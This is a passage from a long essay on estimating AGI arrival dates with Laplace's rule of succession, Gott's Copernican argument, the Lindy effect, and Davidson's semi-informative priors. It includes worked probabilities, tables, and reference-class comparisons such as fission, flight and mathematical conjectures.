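| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 40% | 2041 |

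Under Laplace's rule, the median wait for AGI is about equal to the time already spent, so moving the start date one year later brings the even-odds date about one year nearer. The chance of success within a given period depends almost entirely on the ratio of that period to the time already spent. Ten more years add little to the 79 years since the transistor or the 70 since Dartmouth, so the choice between those two starts hardly changes the chance of AGI within ten years. The chance is much higher if the count starts only 14 years ago.

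The rule assumes that *p* was the same throughout the period, so a person who starts counting in 2012 is claiming that *p* was different for McCarthy's generation, which may be true.

But restarting the count also restarts the uniform prior. At the end of 2012, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in 2013 and a 91% chance by the end of 2022. After 14 years without AGI, the rule's ten-year probability has fallen from 91% to the 40% in the table. A forecaster could equally restart the count at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and get 10/15, or 67%, for the next ten years. Anyone who restarts the count at each breakthrough will always find that AGI is probably close, because restarting itself raises the estimate. So the 40% deserves less trust than the 12%, even if 2012 is the better start date.

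### Gott's argument from a random visit

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at almost the same formula without an urn or a prior. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, reproduces Gott's account of his reasoning:

1. There was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so it fell at a random point in the Wall's total lifetime.
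2. There was therefore a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of that lifetime.
3. At the beginning of the middle half, a quarter of the lifetime is over and the future is three times as long as the past. At the end of it, three quarters are over and the future is a third as long as the past.
4. So there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 8/3 and 24 more years.

The Berlin Wall came down 20 years later. Gott (1993) then published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Gott extended Copernicus's view that the Earth has no special place in the universe to say that an observer has no special place in time.

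If something has lasted *T* years and the present is a random moment in its lifetime, the probability that it will last at least *t* more years is *T*/(*T* + *t*), because the present must fall within the first *T*/(*T* + *t*) of its lifetime. The 50% range for the remaining time is *T*/3 to 3*T*, and the 95% range is *T*/39 to 39*T*.

If we treat the absence of AGI as the thing that has lasted, and count from 1956, *T* is 70 years. The 50% range for the remaining wait is then 23 to 210 years, which means AGI would arrive between roughly 2050 and 2236. The 95% range is from under two years to 2,730 years. The chance of AGI within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, while Laplace's rule gives 12.3%.

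Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show why the two agree so closely. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake and want to estimate the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because one puts a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake in a decade and the other on the chance in a year.

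Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice of trial length by making the trials ever shorter. If each year contains *k* trials, Laplace's chance of no success in the next *t* years is (*kT* + 1)/(*kT* + *kt* + 1). As *k* grows, the ones become negligible and the result approaches *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is Gott's formula, so the seismologists' answer becomes one half.

### The Lindy effect

Outside AI, people call this pattern the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time longer. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians and Lindy's delicatessen. Nassim Taleb made it popular with the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and will probably stay in print for another forty.

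Ord points out that people define the Lindy effect differently. Some say only that the expected remaining life grows with age. Others say that the mean remaining life equals the age, or that the median does, and these can't both be true of the same thing. If the median remaining life always equals the age, the chance of surviving to three times the present age is 1/3, the chance of surviving to four times is 1/4, and the mean is infinite. This version matches Laplace and Gott. A forecaster who applies it to AGI can therefore give a median wait of 70 years but no finite mean.

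Taleb's explanation of the effect is that surviving things have become more robust. For AGI this would be an odd claim, since it would mean that the problem gets harder every year that nobody solves it. Ord shows that it isn't necessary. Let the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet, be a constant *k*. If we know *k*, the probability of waiting longer than *t* is e^(−*kt*), and the time already spent tells us nothing about the time remaining. If we know only that *k* lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum *K*, with all values equally likely, the average of those curves is

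(1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*),

which soon becomes about 1/(*Kt*). It halves whenever *t* doubles, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. The hazard is constant all along, and only our estimate of it falls.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a common and correct objection, which is that the rule treats every trial alike, whereas AGI presumably becomes more likely each year as technology improves. Ord allows the hazard to grow as a power of time, with an unknown multiplier, and finds that the Lindy effect still holds in a weaker form. If the hazard has risen in proportion to the number of years since 1956, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is approximately (*T*/(*T* + *t*))². For *T* = 70, this gives a 23% chance of AGI within ten years and a median wait of 29 years, compared with 12.5% and 70 years if the hazard is constant.

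If the hazard grows *exponentially*, the Lindy effect disappears. We can then infer almost nothing about the remaining wait from the years already spent, so the pessimist has no argument. This case is relevant to AI because several inputs to AI research have grown roughly exponentially for long periods.

### Even odds in the first year

Davidson's main objection is that the uniform prior was absurd from the start. Before the first trial, *N* is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. Someone applying the rule at the end of 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1957 and a 91% chance within ten years. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were optimistic, but highly ambitious technical projects rarely succeed that fast.

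Shorter trials make this problem worse. The chance of success in the first year is 12/13, or 92%, if a trial lasts a month, and over 99% if it lasts a day. As the trial length approaches zero, which is the limit Sevilla and Erdil take, success is practically certain to come immediately.

A listener at Shlegeris's talk suggested that God might just as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris answered that the estimate approaches a limit as the steps get shorter, because success on each draw becomes less likely but there are more draws in a year. The choice of step makes little difference now. After 70 years without success, the chance of AGI within ten more is 11.1% if a trial is a decade, 12.3% if it is a year and 12.5% if it is a month. In 1957, with so little time elapsed, the choice would have made a large difference.

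Seventy years of failure have corrected the uniform prior's assumption that AGI would be easy, but the prior still matters because it puts very little probability on low success rates. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* criticizes it for treating a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes rarely succeed.

If the true chance of AGI were 1 in 500 a year, seventy years in a row without success would be unsurprising, with a probability of 87%. But the uniform prior gives a total probability of only 0.2% to all rates that low or lower, and seventy failures only partly make up for that low starting probability.

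The rule is also fragile if AGI might never come. Sevilla and Erdil note that every rule of this family assumes that success will come eventually, which is why the chance in Laplace's formula approaches 100% as *n* grows. A small amount of doubt on this point has a startling effect:

- If a forecaster sets aside 1% for the possibility that *p* is exactly zero and keeps Laplace's prior for the rest, 70 failures raise that 1% to 42%. The ten-year chance of AGI falls from 12.3% to 7.2%.
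- If the forecaster sets aside 10%, it rises to 89%, and the ten-year chance falls to 1.4%.

The jump happens because a run of 70 failures had a probability of only 1 in 71 under the uniform prior, so almost any rival hypothesis under which failure was likely becomes much more probable after such a run. This makes the 12 per cent figure much less stable than it appears from its derivation, but it is no reason to think that AGI is impossible.

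Sevilla and Erdil accept most of this. They warn that their rule is too aggressive in the same cases as Laplace's, and that it performs badly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They recommend it as a quick estimate for people with no better information. Davidson thinks we have better information, and replaces the 50% for the first year with a much lower figure based on the record of other technologies.

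He illustrates the point with a building that went up a month ago. By Laplace's rule it should stand for about another month, which is silly, because we know how long buildings last. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* partly defends the rule against this example. A month would be a wrong but reasonable guess for someone who had never seen a building, since any method would go wrong with so little data. That's a fair defence, but it doesn't apply to anyone who has seen buildings and knows roughly how long they last.

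### Caves's attack on the random moment

Caves, a physicist, has a different objection, to Gott rather than Laplace. Gott first assumes that his visit fell at a random point in the Wall's lifetime. Caves agrees that this is reasonable for someone who finds a thing in progress and doesn't know how old it is. But Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. Caves argues that once we know the age, the randomness of the visit makes no difference. He says we should take whatever we believed beforehand about the total lifetime, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

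Several of his examples show what goes wrong otherwise. By Gott's rule, a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday has an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In another example, kidnappers tell a prisoner that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and he later wakes to find that it has run for 20. By Gott's rule, he has a two in three chance of having at least ten more minutes, but he knows that he has exactly ten.

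In 1999 Caves compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average across the six bets, but he declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had since died and that Caves would have won every bet.

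According to Ord, Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway plays that were running on the day his paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% ranges. Gott also followed the 313 world leaders then in power, and reports a success rate of 94.55% in *Space Longevity*. These results don't refute Caves's objection, because he agrees that the rule works for a sample chosen without regard to age and denies only that it works for a particular dog whose age we know.

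Ord makes a similar distinction between calibration and accuracy. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2036, and that every year from 1956 onwards somebody had estimated that the remaining wait would equal the time already spent. Every forecast made before 1996 would have given too early a date and every forecast made after it too late a date, so half would have erred in each direction. The same would be true for any other arrival date. But the 1976 forecast would have been for 1996, 40 years too early, and the 2016 forecast would have been for 2076, 40 years too late.

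We also have reason to doubt that people ask about AGI at a random moment in the wait. Gott happened to see the Berlin Wall while touring Europe, but people who ask about AGI in 2026 mostly ask because AI is in the news. If interest rises as AGI gets closer, people will typically ask late in the wait, and Gott's rule will overestimate the time remaining.

Laplace's rule doesn't assume that we are observing at a random moment, so this part of Caves's criticism doesn't apply to it. But it needs the same kind of prior as Gott's method. Caves shows that Gott's predictions are correct if, before any observation, the probability that the thing lasts longer than *T* falls off as 1/*T*. Laplace's rule gives a run of *N* failures a probability of 1/(*N* + 1), which is the discrete version of the same curve. Caves thinks such a prior is appropriate only when we can't identify any time scale, and that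 we usually can identify one for human creations.

Caves's own example of a long wait is the Chicago Cubs. In 2008 they hadn't won the World Series since 1908, so Gott's rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years. They won in 2016. If each of the 30 clubs has an equal chance every season, the probability of such a drought is 3.5%. AGI has no comparison group like the other 29 clubs, so elapsed time is a more useful guide than it was for the Cubs. Even so, Caves advised watching the thing itself, because "readily available current information is more cogent than prior information".

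### Demons and idiots

Another listener at Stanford asked Shlegeris how the argument differs for anything else, and the discussion turned to the risk of somebody summoning a demon next year. People have been trying for about 5,000 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 5,002 for next year and about 1% for the next 50 years, which few people would insure against. The rule gives a higher chance when the record is shorter, so a society for summoning demons founded in 1956 would have the same 12.3% chance of success by 2036 as AI research. Davidson makes the same objection using the example of a ladder to the moon. The rule takes no account of any of the reasons for thinking that AGI is possible and demons aren't.

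Shlegeris conceded the point about demons but defended the rule more modestly, saying that a forecaster who uses it is "at least limiting how much of an idiot you can be". He gave the example of someone who puts a 50% chance on nuclear war with China within three years. Counting from 1945, the rule as applied in 2020 gives less than 4% for a three-year period, so that person has to explain why these three years are so different. The listener replied that the rule strictly sets no limit, since a forecaster can get any answer by adjusting the prior. Shlegeris said that in practice, people who use the rule seem to end up less foolish.

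Sempere (2023) set up one test of Laplace's rule by applying it to open mathematical conjectures. He planned to count how many had been solved after three, five and ten years, and said he would become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields if the count fell outside his 99% range. Even a good result would be stronger evidence about conjectures than about AGI, which is a single case.

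For AGI, Shlegeris's modest use of the rule works best in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Counting from 1956, the odds of AGI in 2027 are 1 to 71. To give AGI an even chance of arriving that year, a forecaster would need evidence that is 71 times as probable if AGI is about to arrive as if it isn't. For even odds by the end of 2036, the evidence would only have to be about seven times as probable. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI, on their demanding definition, about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The rule gives 25%, and evidence only twice as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't would raise that to about 40%.

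## Choosing a starting probability from other technologies

Laplace's rule gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, but the 50% chance it gave for 1957 still inflates this estimate, even after seventy years without AGI. Other standard priors also start too high. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, gives AGI an 82% chance of arriving within the first ten years of research.

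In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failures but chooses the starting probability by looking at how other hard projects have gone. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

### The four inputs

The first-trial probability is the chance of success one would have given to the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central figure is 1/300.

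The number of *virtual successes* controls how fast real failures lower the estimated chance of success. Laplace's rule starts with one virtual success and one virtual failure, as if both had been observed before the first real trial. Davidson lets both numbers vary, and the first-trial probability is the share of these virtual trials that succeeded. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means 299 virtual failures. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 real failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small. He prefers between a half and one virtual success, and mostly uses one.

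The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also tries 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and 5000 BC, on the ground that people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, from 4.2% to 0.2%. He considers the lower figure misleading because technology moved so slowly in ancient times. If each year is weighted by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only about 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

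The last input is the definition of a trial, which in this section is one calendar year. (Davidson also counts researchers and computation, which give higher figures.)

### The formula and its results

Call the first-trial probability *p*₁, and assume one virtual success. After *N* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(1/*p*₁ + *N*).

To get the chance that the next *n* years all fail, one multiplies the chances of failure for each year. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

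(1/*p*₁ − 1 + *N*)/(1/*p*₁ − 1 + *N* + *n*),

so the chance of at least one success within *n* years is

*n*/(1/*p*₁ − 1 + *N* + *n*).

When *p*₁ = 1/2, this is Laplace's formula from the previous section. Before any trials, the median wait is 1/*p*₁ − 1 years, so a forecaster who chose *p*₁ = 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

Davidson made his forecast from the end of 2020, when 64 years had passed without general AI and 16 remained until the end of 2036. His central estimate is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The table gives the same calculation from the end of 2026, with ten years remaining, for three start dates.

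| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from 2020, counting from 1956 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026, counting from 1956 | The same, counting from 1947 | The same, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12.3% | 11.1% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
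| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it makes no visible difference whether the count starts with the transistor or with Dartmouth. Even starting in 2012, which more than tripled the chance under Laplace's rule, adds only half a percentage point to the ten-year chance. The first-trial probability matters far more, because the ten-year chance changes by a factor of six across the range Davidson favours, from 1/1000 to 1/100.

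Seventy years without AGI barely lower the forecast if the starting probability is 1/300. Someone who started there at the end of 1956 would have given AGI a 3.2% chance of arriving within ten years, and after seventy failures would give it a 2.6% chance of arriving within the next ten. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut the ten-year chance from 91% to 12%. The forecaster who chose 1/300 had already allowed for 299 failures, so another 70 were not very surprising.

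Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to doubt very confident forecasts that it will arrive soon, but does little to show that it is extremely unlikely to. A forecaster who now gives AGI a 1% chance within a decade would have had to expect in 1956 that it would take something like a thousand years. That expectation may be reasonable, but the forecaster would need to defend it separately.

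The lower starting guess also fixes two weaknesses of Laplace's rule. One is that the rule's forecasts depend on the length of a trial. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research. The first-trial probability is 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. Both give the same 3.8% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036.

Laplace's rule is also fragile if AGI might be impossible. Under the rule, a 1% initial probability that AGI can never arrive grows to 42% after seventy failures. With a starting probability of 1/300, seventy failures in a row had an 81% chance of happening even if AGI is possible, so the 1% grows only to 1.2%.

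### Where one in 300 comes from

Davidson takes his range from four reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He calls the arguments from all four fairly weak.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. AGI fits well, since it has been a central aim of AI research from the beginning and most relevant experts think it is possible in principle. Such fields have a good record, and Davidson lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. He thinks it would be wrong to give AI research only a tiny chance of reaching one of its main goals within a century.

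He then puts numbers on that judgement. A chance of at least 3% in the first hundred years requires a first-trial probability above 1/3000. A 25% chance over the same period gives 1/300, which he calls conservative, and a 50% chance in the first *fifty* years gives 1/50, which he calls optimistic. The formula only converts these percentages into yearly figures, and the highest is sixty times the lowest. Two objections to using this class at all are that success varies greatly between fields and that AGI may be harder than anything on the list.

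Another class, developments that transformed work and society, suggests an upper limit on the probability of AGI. AGI would be one of these, so its probability should be no higher than that of a transformative development of any kind. Davidson counts two in 10,000 years, the Neolithic revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That is one every 5,000 years, but he assumes that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the yearly chance in the 1950s to between 1/130 and 1/40. Both cases show that large effects have happened before, which is a reply to people who dismiss AGI because its effects would be too large to be believable. But two cases are very few, and AGI might be a bigger change than either, in which case it has no precedent.

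The third class consists of the other transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. A forecaster who gives every such project a generous first-trial probability will predict an implausibly large number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that there are ten projects and that together they should produce fewer than half a breakthrough in a decade, so he limits the first-trial probability to 1/100. By the formula above, this limit is right only if researchers in the ten fields have already been trying for about ninety years without success. For brand-new fields, 1/100 would mean nearly one breakthrough a decade. He puts very little weight on the exact figure, but the check is useful for any method of this kind.

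The fourth class is mathematical conjectures, which has the best data and, in his view, the least relevance.

Davidson combined the four by judgement, without a formula, and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, also stresses that the choice of classes makes a really big difference to the conclusions. (It gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036, and the first-trial probability is 1/300.)

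### Fission, flight and the Moon

One can test the main class on cases with well-known dates.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained the first clear evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months later.

Aeroplanes took much longer. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design that had fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, which is still the basic layout. Orville Wright made the first powered, controlled flight 104 years later, on 17 December 1903. Astronauts landed on the Moon almost 66 years after that flight, on 20 July 1969.

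In the next table, we treat each interval as the median wait for a project of its kind and work out the first-trial probability that would give that median. We then apply that probability to AGI from the end of 2026, counting from 1956.

| Case | Median wait in years | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to the bomb | 7 | 1/8 | 11.5% |
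| First powered flight to the Moon landing | 66 | 1/67 | 6.8% |
| Davidson's 11 successes | 75 | 1/76 | 6.5% |
| Cayley's design to powered flight | 104 | 1/105 | 5.4% |
| Davidson's central estimate for AGI | 299 | 1/300 | 2.6% |

The wait for the aeroplane was about fifteen times as long as the wait for the bomb, but the chances of AGI estimated from them differ only by a factor of two. This is because seventy years of failure lower a high starting probability more than a low one, and would already have corrected most of the error of somebody who expected AGI to come as quickly as the bomb.

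Each interval also depends on the chosen start date. The bomb took under seven years from the discovery of fission, but 12 from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Davidson starts in 1930, before anybody knew about the strong nuclear force, and gets 15. For the aeroplane, one could start with the flying machines that Leonardo da Vinci drew in the 1480s, which makes the wait about 420 years and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 2%.

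The Moon landing is the oddest of these cases, because the Wright brothers weren't trying to reach the Moon. If the count should start when people begin trying, one might choose 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal, and get eight years. But 1903, the year of the Wrights' first flight, is also defensible, because the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky happened to publish his work on reaching space by rocket that year.

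Of these starting points, Cayley's is probably more like Dartmouth than the discovery of fission is. By early 1939 physicists understood the basic mechanism and several of them could see that it might be used in a weapon, and the American government later spent about two billion dollars on building one. The researchers at Dartmouth had a goal and some promising ideas, but no mechanism that anybody knew would work if they made it large enough. Cayley had the right general design for an airplane but no engine light enough to power it, and nobody in 1799 could have said when there would be one.

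### What a list of successes leaves out

All these projects succeeded, which is why people remember their dates. Davidson admits that his list is biased in the same way. The four examples in his summary are the atomic bomb, the discovery of how DNA carries genetic information, antibiotics, and the progress from no aeroplanes to landing on the Moon. By his dates they took 15, 30, 62 and 69 years, a median of 46, compared with 75 for his longer list of 11. Choosing the most striking cases seems to have lowered the median by almost thirty years, even before accounting for projects that failed.

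Leaving out the failures has a larger effect. Suppose a hundred equally difficult projects all began a century ago, each with the same fixed chance of success every year. A historian records only those that have succeeded and finds the median time they took.

| Yearly chance of success | Projects that succeed within a century | Median wait among those successes | True median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
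| 1/100 | 63 | 38 years | 69 years |
| 1/300 | 28 | 46 years | 208 years |
| 1/1000 | 10 | 49 years | 693 years |

The true median wait rises tenfold from the first row to the last, but the historian's figure hardly changes. It can't go much above 50 years because waits longer than a century are left out. The dates of the successes therefore give almost no information about how hard the projects were. That information is in the number of failures, which the historian didn't record.

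One of Davidson's reviewers proposed "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" as a reference class, with immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon as examples. Only flying to the Moon has been achieved, so it is the only one likely to appear on a list of great technical achievements. Such a list would also leave out more ordinary projects that haven't yet succeeded, such as fusion power, which researchers have pursued for about as long as AGI.

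Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 includes an allowance for this bias. At least six of his 11 successes took 75 years or less. At 1/300, only 20% of projects succeed within 75 years, so six successes imply roughly 30 projects. His estimate in effect assumes that the list is missing about 19 comparable projects that had not succeeded after 75 years. Nobody seems to have counted how many such projects there are. Davidson suggests collecting the central aims of many scientific fields and seeing how often researchers achieved them, or checking what share of bold predictions made between 1850 and 1920 came true.

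The data on mathematical conjectures are better in this respect. AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open, and Davidson uses its work to estimate a chance of about 1/170 that mathematicians will resolve an open one in the next year. Epoch AI says the data cover how long the conjectures took to be resolved "(if indeed they were)", which suggests that unresolved ones are included. They need to be, because a list of only solved problems can miss very long waits. A list compiled in 1990 would have left out Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down in about 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved more than 350 years later, in 1994.

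Lists of notable conjectures may have the opposite bias. A conjecture proved within a month rarely has time to become notable, so these lists probably contain too many slow cases.

If a conjecture has a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year, regardless of its age, then half of all conjectures stay open for more than about 118 years. For AGI, a fixed yearly chance of 1/170 gives a 5.7% probability over the ten years to 2036. If 1/170 is instead a starting estimate, since lowered by seventy years without AGI, the probability is 4.0%. But a conjecture is one precise statement that a single proof settles, while AGI looks more like a large collection of problems with no agreed list. That difference is a good reason for Davidson to call conjectures the least informative class.

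### Which year was the first trial?

Unlike the first draw from an urn, the first trial of AGI is hard to identify. Researchers in 1957 wrote programs that proved simple theorems or played draughts, but nobody built and tested a candidate for general AI. On this view, the 1/300 for 1957 is the probability of something that couldn't have happened, and many of the seventy "failures" were years of preparation.

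Davidson discusses a closely related objection, that AGI will come in stages that build on each other rather than from a series of independent draws. He accepts this description and gives three replies.

The first is to start counting later. If AGI was out of reach for the first ten years, the count can start in 1966, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

The second is to model the stages of development. Davidson supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty, and keeps the total chance of success in the first century at 25%. This makes success in the early years very unlikely, as it should be, and shifts that probability to later years. As of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 therefore rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

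This result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain, so the disagreement is again about how much is left to do. Suppose we knew that three were still missing in 2020, after 64 years of work on each. Even Laplace's generous rule gives each one only a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This calculation assumes success with one doesn't change the chances of the others, which Davidson calls fairly unrealistic.

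His third reply is that the answer depends much more on the inputs than on the picture of repeated draws. Any reasonable curve based on the same view of AGI's difficulty and a similar rate of learning from failure should give a probability within a factor of two of his. He doesn't claim to have proved this.

He offers the result only as a starting point, since it ignores what AI systems can do, and he gives reasons to adjust it in both directions. Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his, which is a reason to raise it. In 2021 he also thought the best systems were too far from AGI for it to arrive in the next few years, which was a reason to lower it. He wrote this before AI systems were doing much of the work of programmers, so a forecaster today would have to reassess how far the best systems are from AGI.

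With a lower starting probability, a forecaster needs stronger evidence to reach the same forecast. At 1/300, the odds of AGI by the end of 2036 are 10 to 369. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence about 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, compared with seven times under Laplace's rule. To reach the Forecasting Research Institute's 40% by 2050, the evidence has to be about ten times as probable, compared with twice under Laplace's rule. The factor of 37 for even odds by 2036 falls to 17 with a starting probability of 1/100 and rises to 107 with 1/1000. Counting from the transistor instead of Dartmouth raises it from 37 to 38.

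## Counting researchers and computation instead of years

The calculations from seventy years of failure treat 1960 and 2026 as equal chances to build AGI, although only a few small groups worked on AI in 1960 and it is now a large industry. If the chance of success in a year depends on how much work people do that year, it makes more sense to count the work than the years.

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris gives a second version of the urn, in which God draws a ball each time a researcher finishes a year of thinking about AI. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years shortened his estimated wait from a median of about 60 years to "10 years or less".

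### How much of the work is recent

Nobody seems to have a good count of AI researchers over time. Davidson looked for one and found only headcounts at particular dates and figures for conference attendance and papers, which imply growth of 3% to 21% a year. He prefers a figure from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, which put average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers at 11.4% a year over twenty years. Shlegeris guessed that ten times as many clever 18-year-olds were choosing AI as a decade earlier, which would be growth of 26% a year.

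Computation has grown much faster. The computation available for training a leading model is growing 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

If the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11.4% a year, it has nearly tripled in the last ten years, so 66% of it dates from that period. Those ten years make up only 14% of the time since Dartmouth. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, 72% of the total was done in the last twelve months.

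### Why the seventy years cancel out

In the version of Laplace's rule with very short trials, the chance that a run of *T* failed years lasts another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). We can put effort in place of time. Let *E* be all the effort so far, and let the total grow at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* more years it is *E*e^(*gt*). The chance that AGI has still not arrived is then

*E* / (*E*e^(*gt*)) = e^(−*gt*).

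The past effort *E* cancels, so the median wait depends only on the growth rate *g* and not on the seventy years elapsed. The wait is ln 2/*g*, which is 6.9 years when *g* is 10% a year, in line with Shlegeris's estimate. Starting the count with the transistor or with Dartmouth gives the same result, as long as the early years contain a negligible share of the work.

Growth has two effects that cancel each other. Each year 10% more researchers draw from the urn, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. But the record of failure is also 10% longer, which lowers the estimated chance of success for each draw by the same factor. The chance of AGI in the coming year therefore stays the same.

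If research effort grows 10% a year, all AI research since 1956 amounts to 1/*g*, or ten years, of work at the present rate. A forecaster who counts effort is therefore like someone who has watched a field of today's size fail to build general AI for ten years. The median wait would be ten years if the field stopped growing now, and seven if it kept growing.

The next table applies the formula to several growth rates. The third column has two meanings, because 1 − e^(−10*g*) is both the share of all effort that fell in the last ten years and the chance of AGI in the next ten. (For fast growth, *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so fivefold growth means *g* = 1.61.)

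| What grows | Growth a year | Share of effort in the last ten years, and chance of AGI in the next ten | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, slowest source | 3% | 26% | 23 years |
| Research, by AI papers | 11.4% | 66% | 6.4 years |
| Research, fastest source | 21% | 85% | 3.6 years |
| Training computation, Epoch AI's rate | 3.6-fold | over 99.99% | 6.5 months |
| Training computation, a faster rate | fivefold | over 99.99% | 5 months |

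### Where the rule breaks

The last two rows can't be right. Somebody who applied the rule to computation growing fivefold a year would expect AGI within about five months, and would have expected the same last year and the year before.

The problem with the rule is that it gives every doubling of total effort a 50% chance of producing AGI, however many doublings have already failed. At 10% or 11% growth, research effort has doubled about ten times since Dartmouth. Under the rule, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000, which is evidence against the rule but does not refute it.

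Counting computation gives an absurd result. Davidson starts the count with the computation one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost around $4.6 million. The largest amount used on one system had therefore grown about 460 quadrillion times, or nearly 59 doublings. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1956 and knew how computation would grow would have put the chance of no AGI by 2020 at 1 in 460 quadrillion.

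The formula also assumes that growth continues. If that growth is 3.6-fold a year, the largest training run of 2036 would use 365,000 times as much computation as the largest of 2026. Davidson projected that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold over sixteen years, or about 18-fold over ten. Even with that fall, the cost of the largest run would have to rise about 20,000-fold, and it is hard to see who would pay for it.

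### Davidson's percentages

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to researcher-years, with growth of 8% a year, and got a 71% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. He didn't believe it, for the same reason he didn't believe the 50% for 1957. He instead reuses the low first-trial probability from his calendar estimate and defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. With steady growth, every year then contains the same number of trials, whereas counting each researcher-year as a trial gives more of them every year.

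He defends this unit with a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*.

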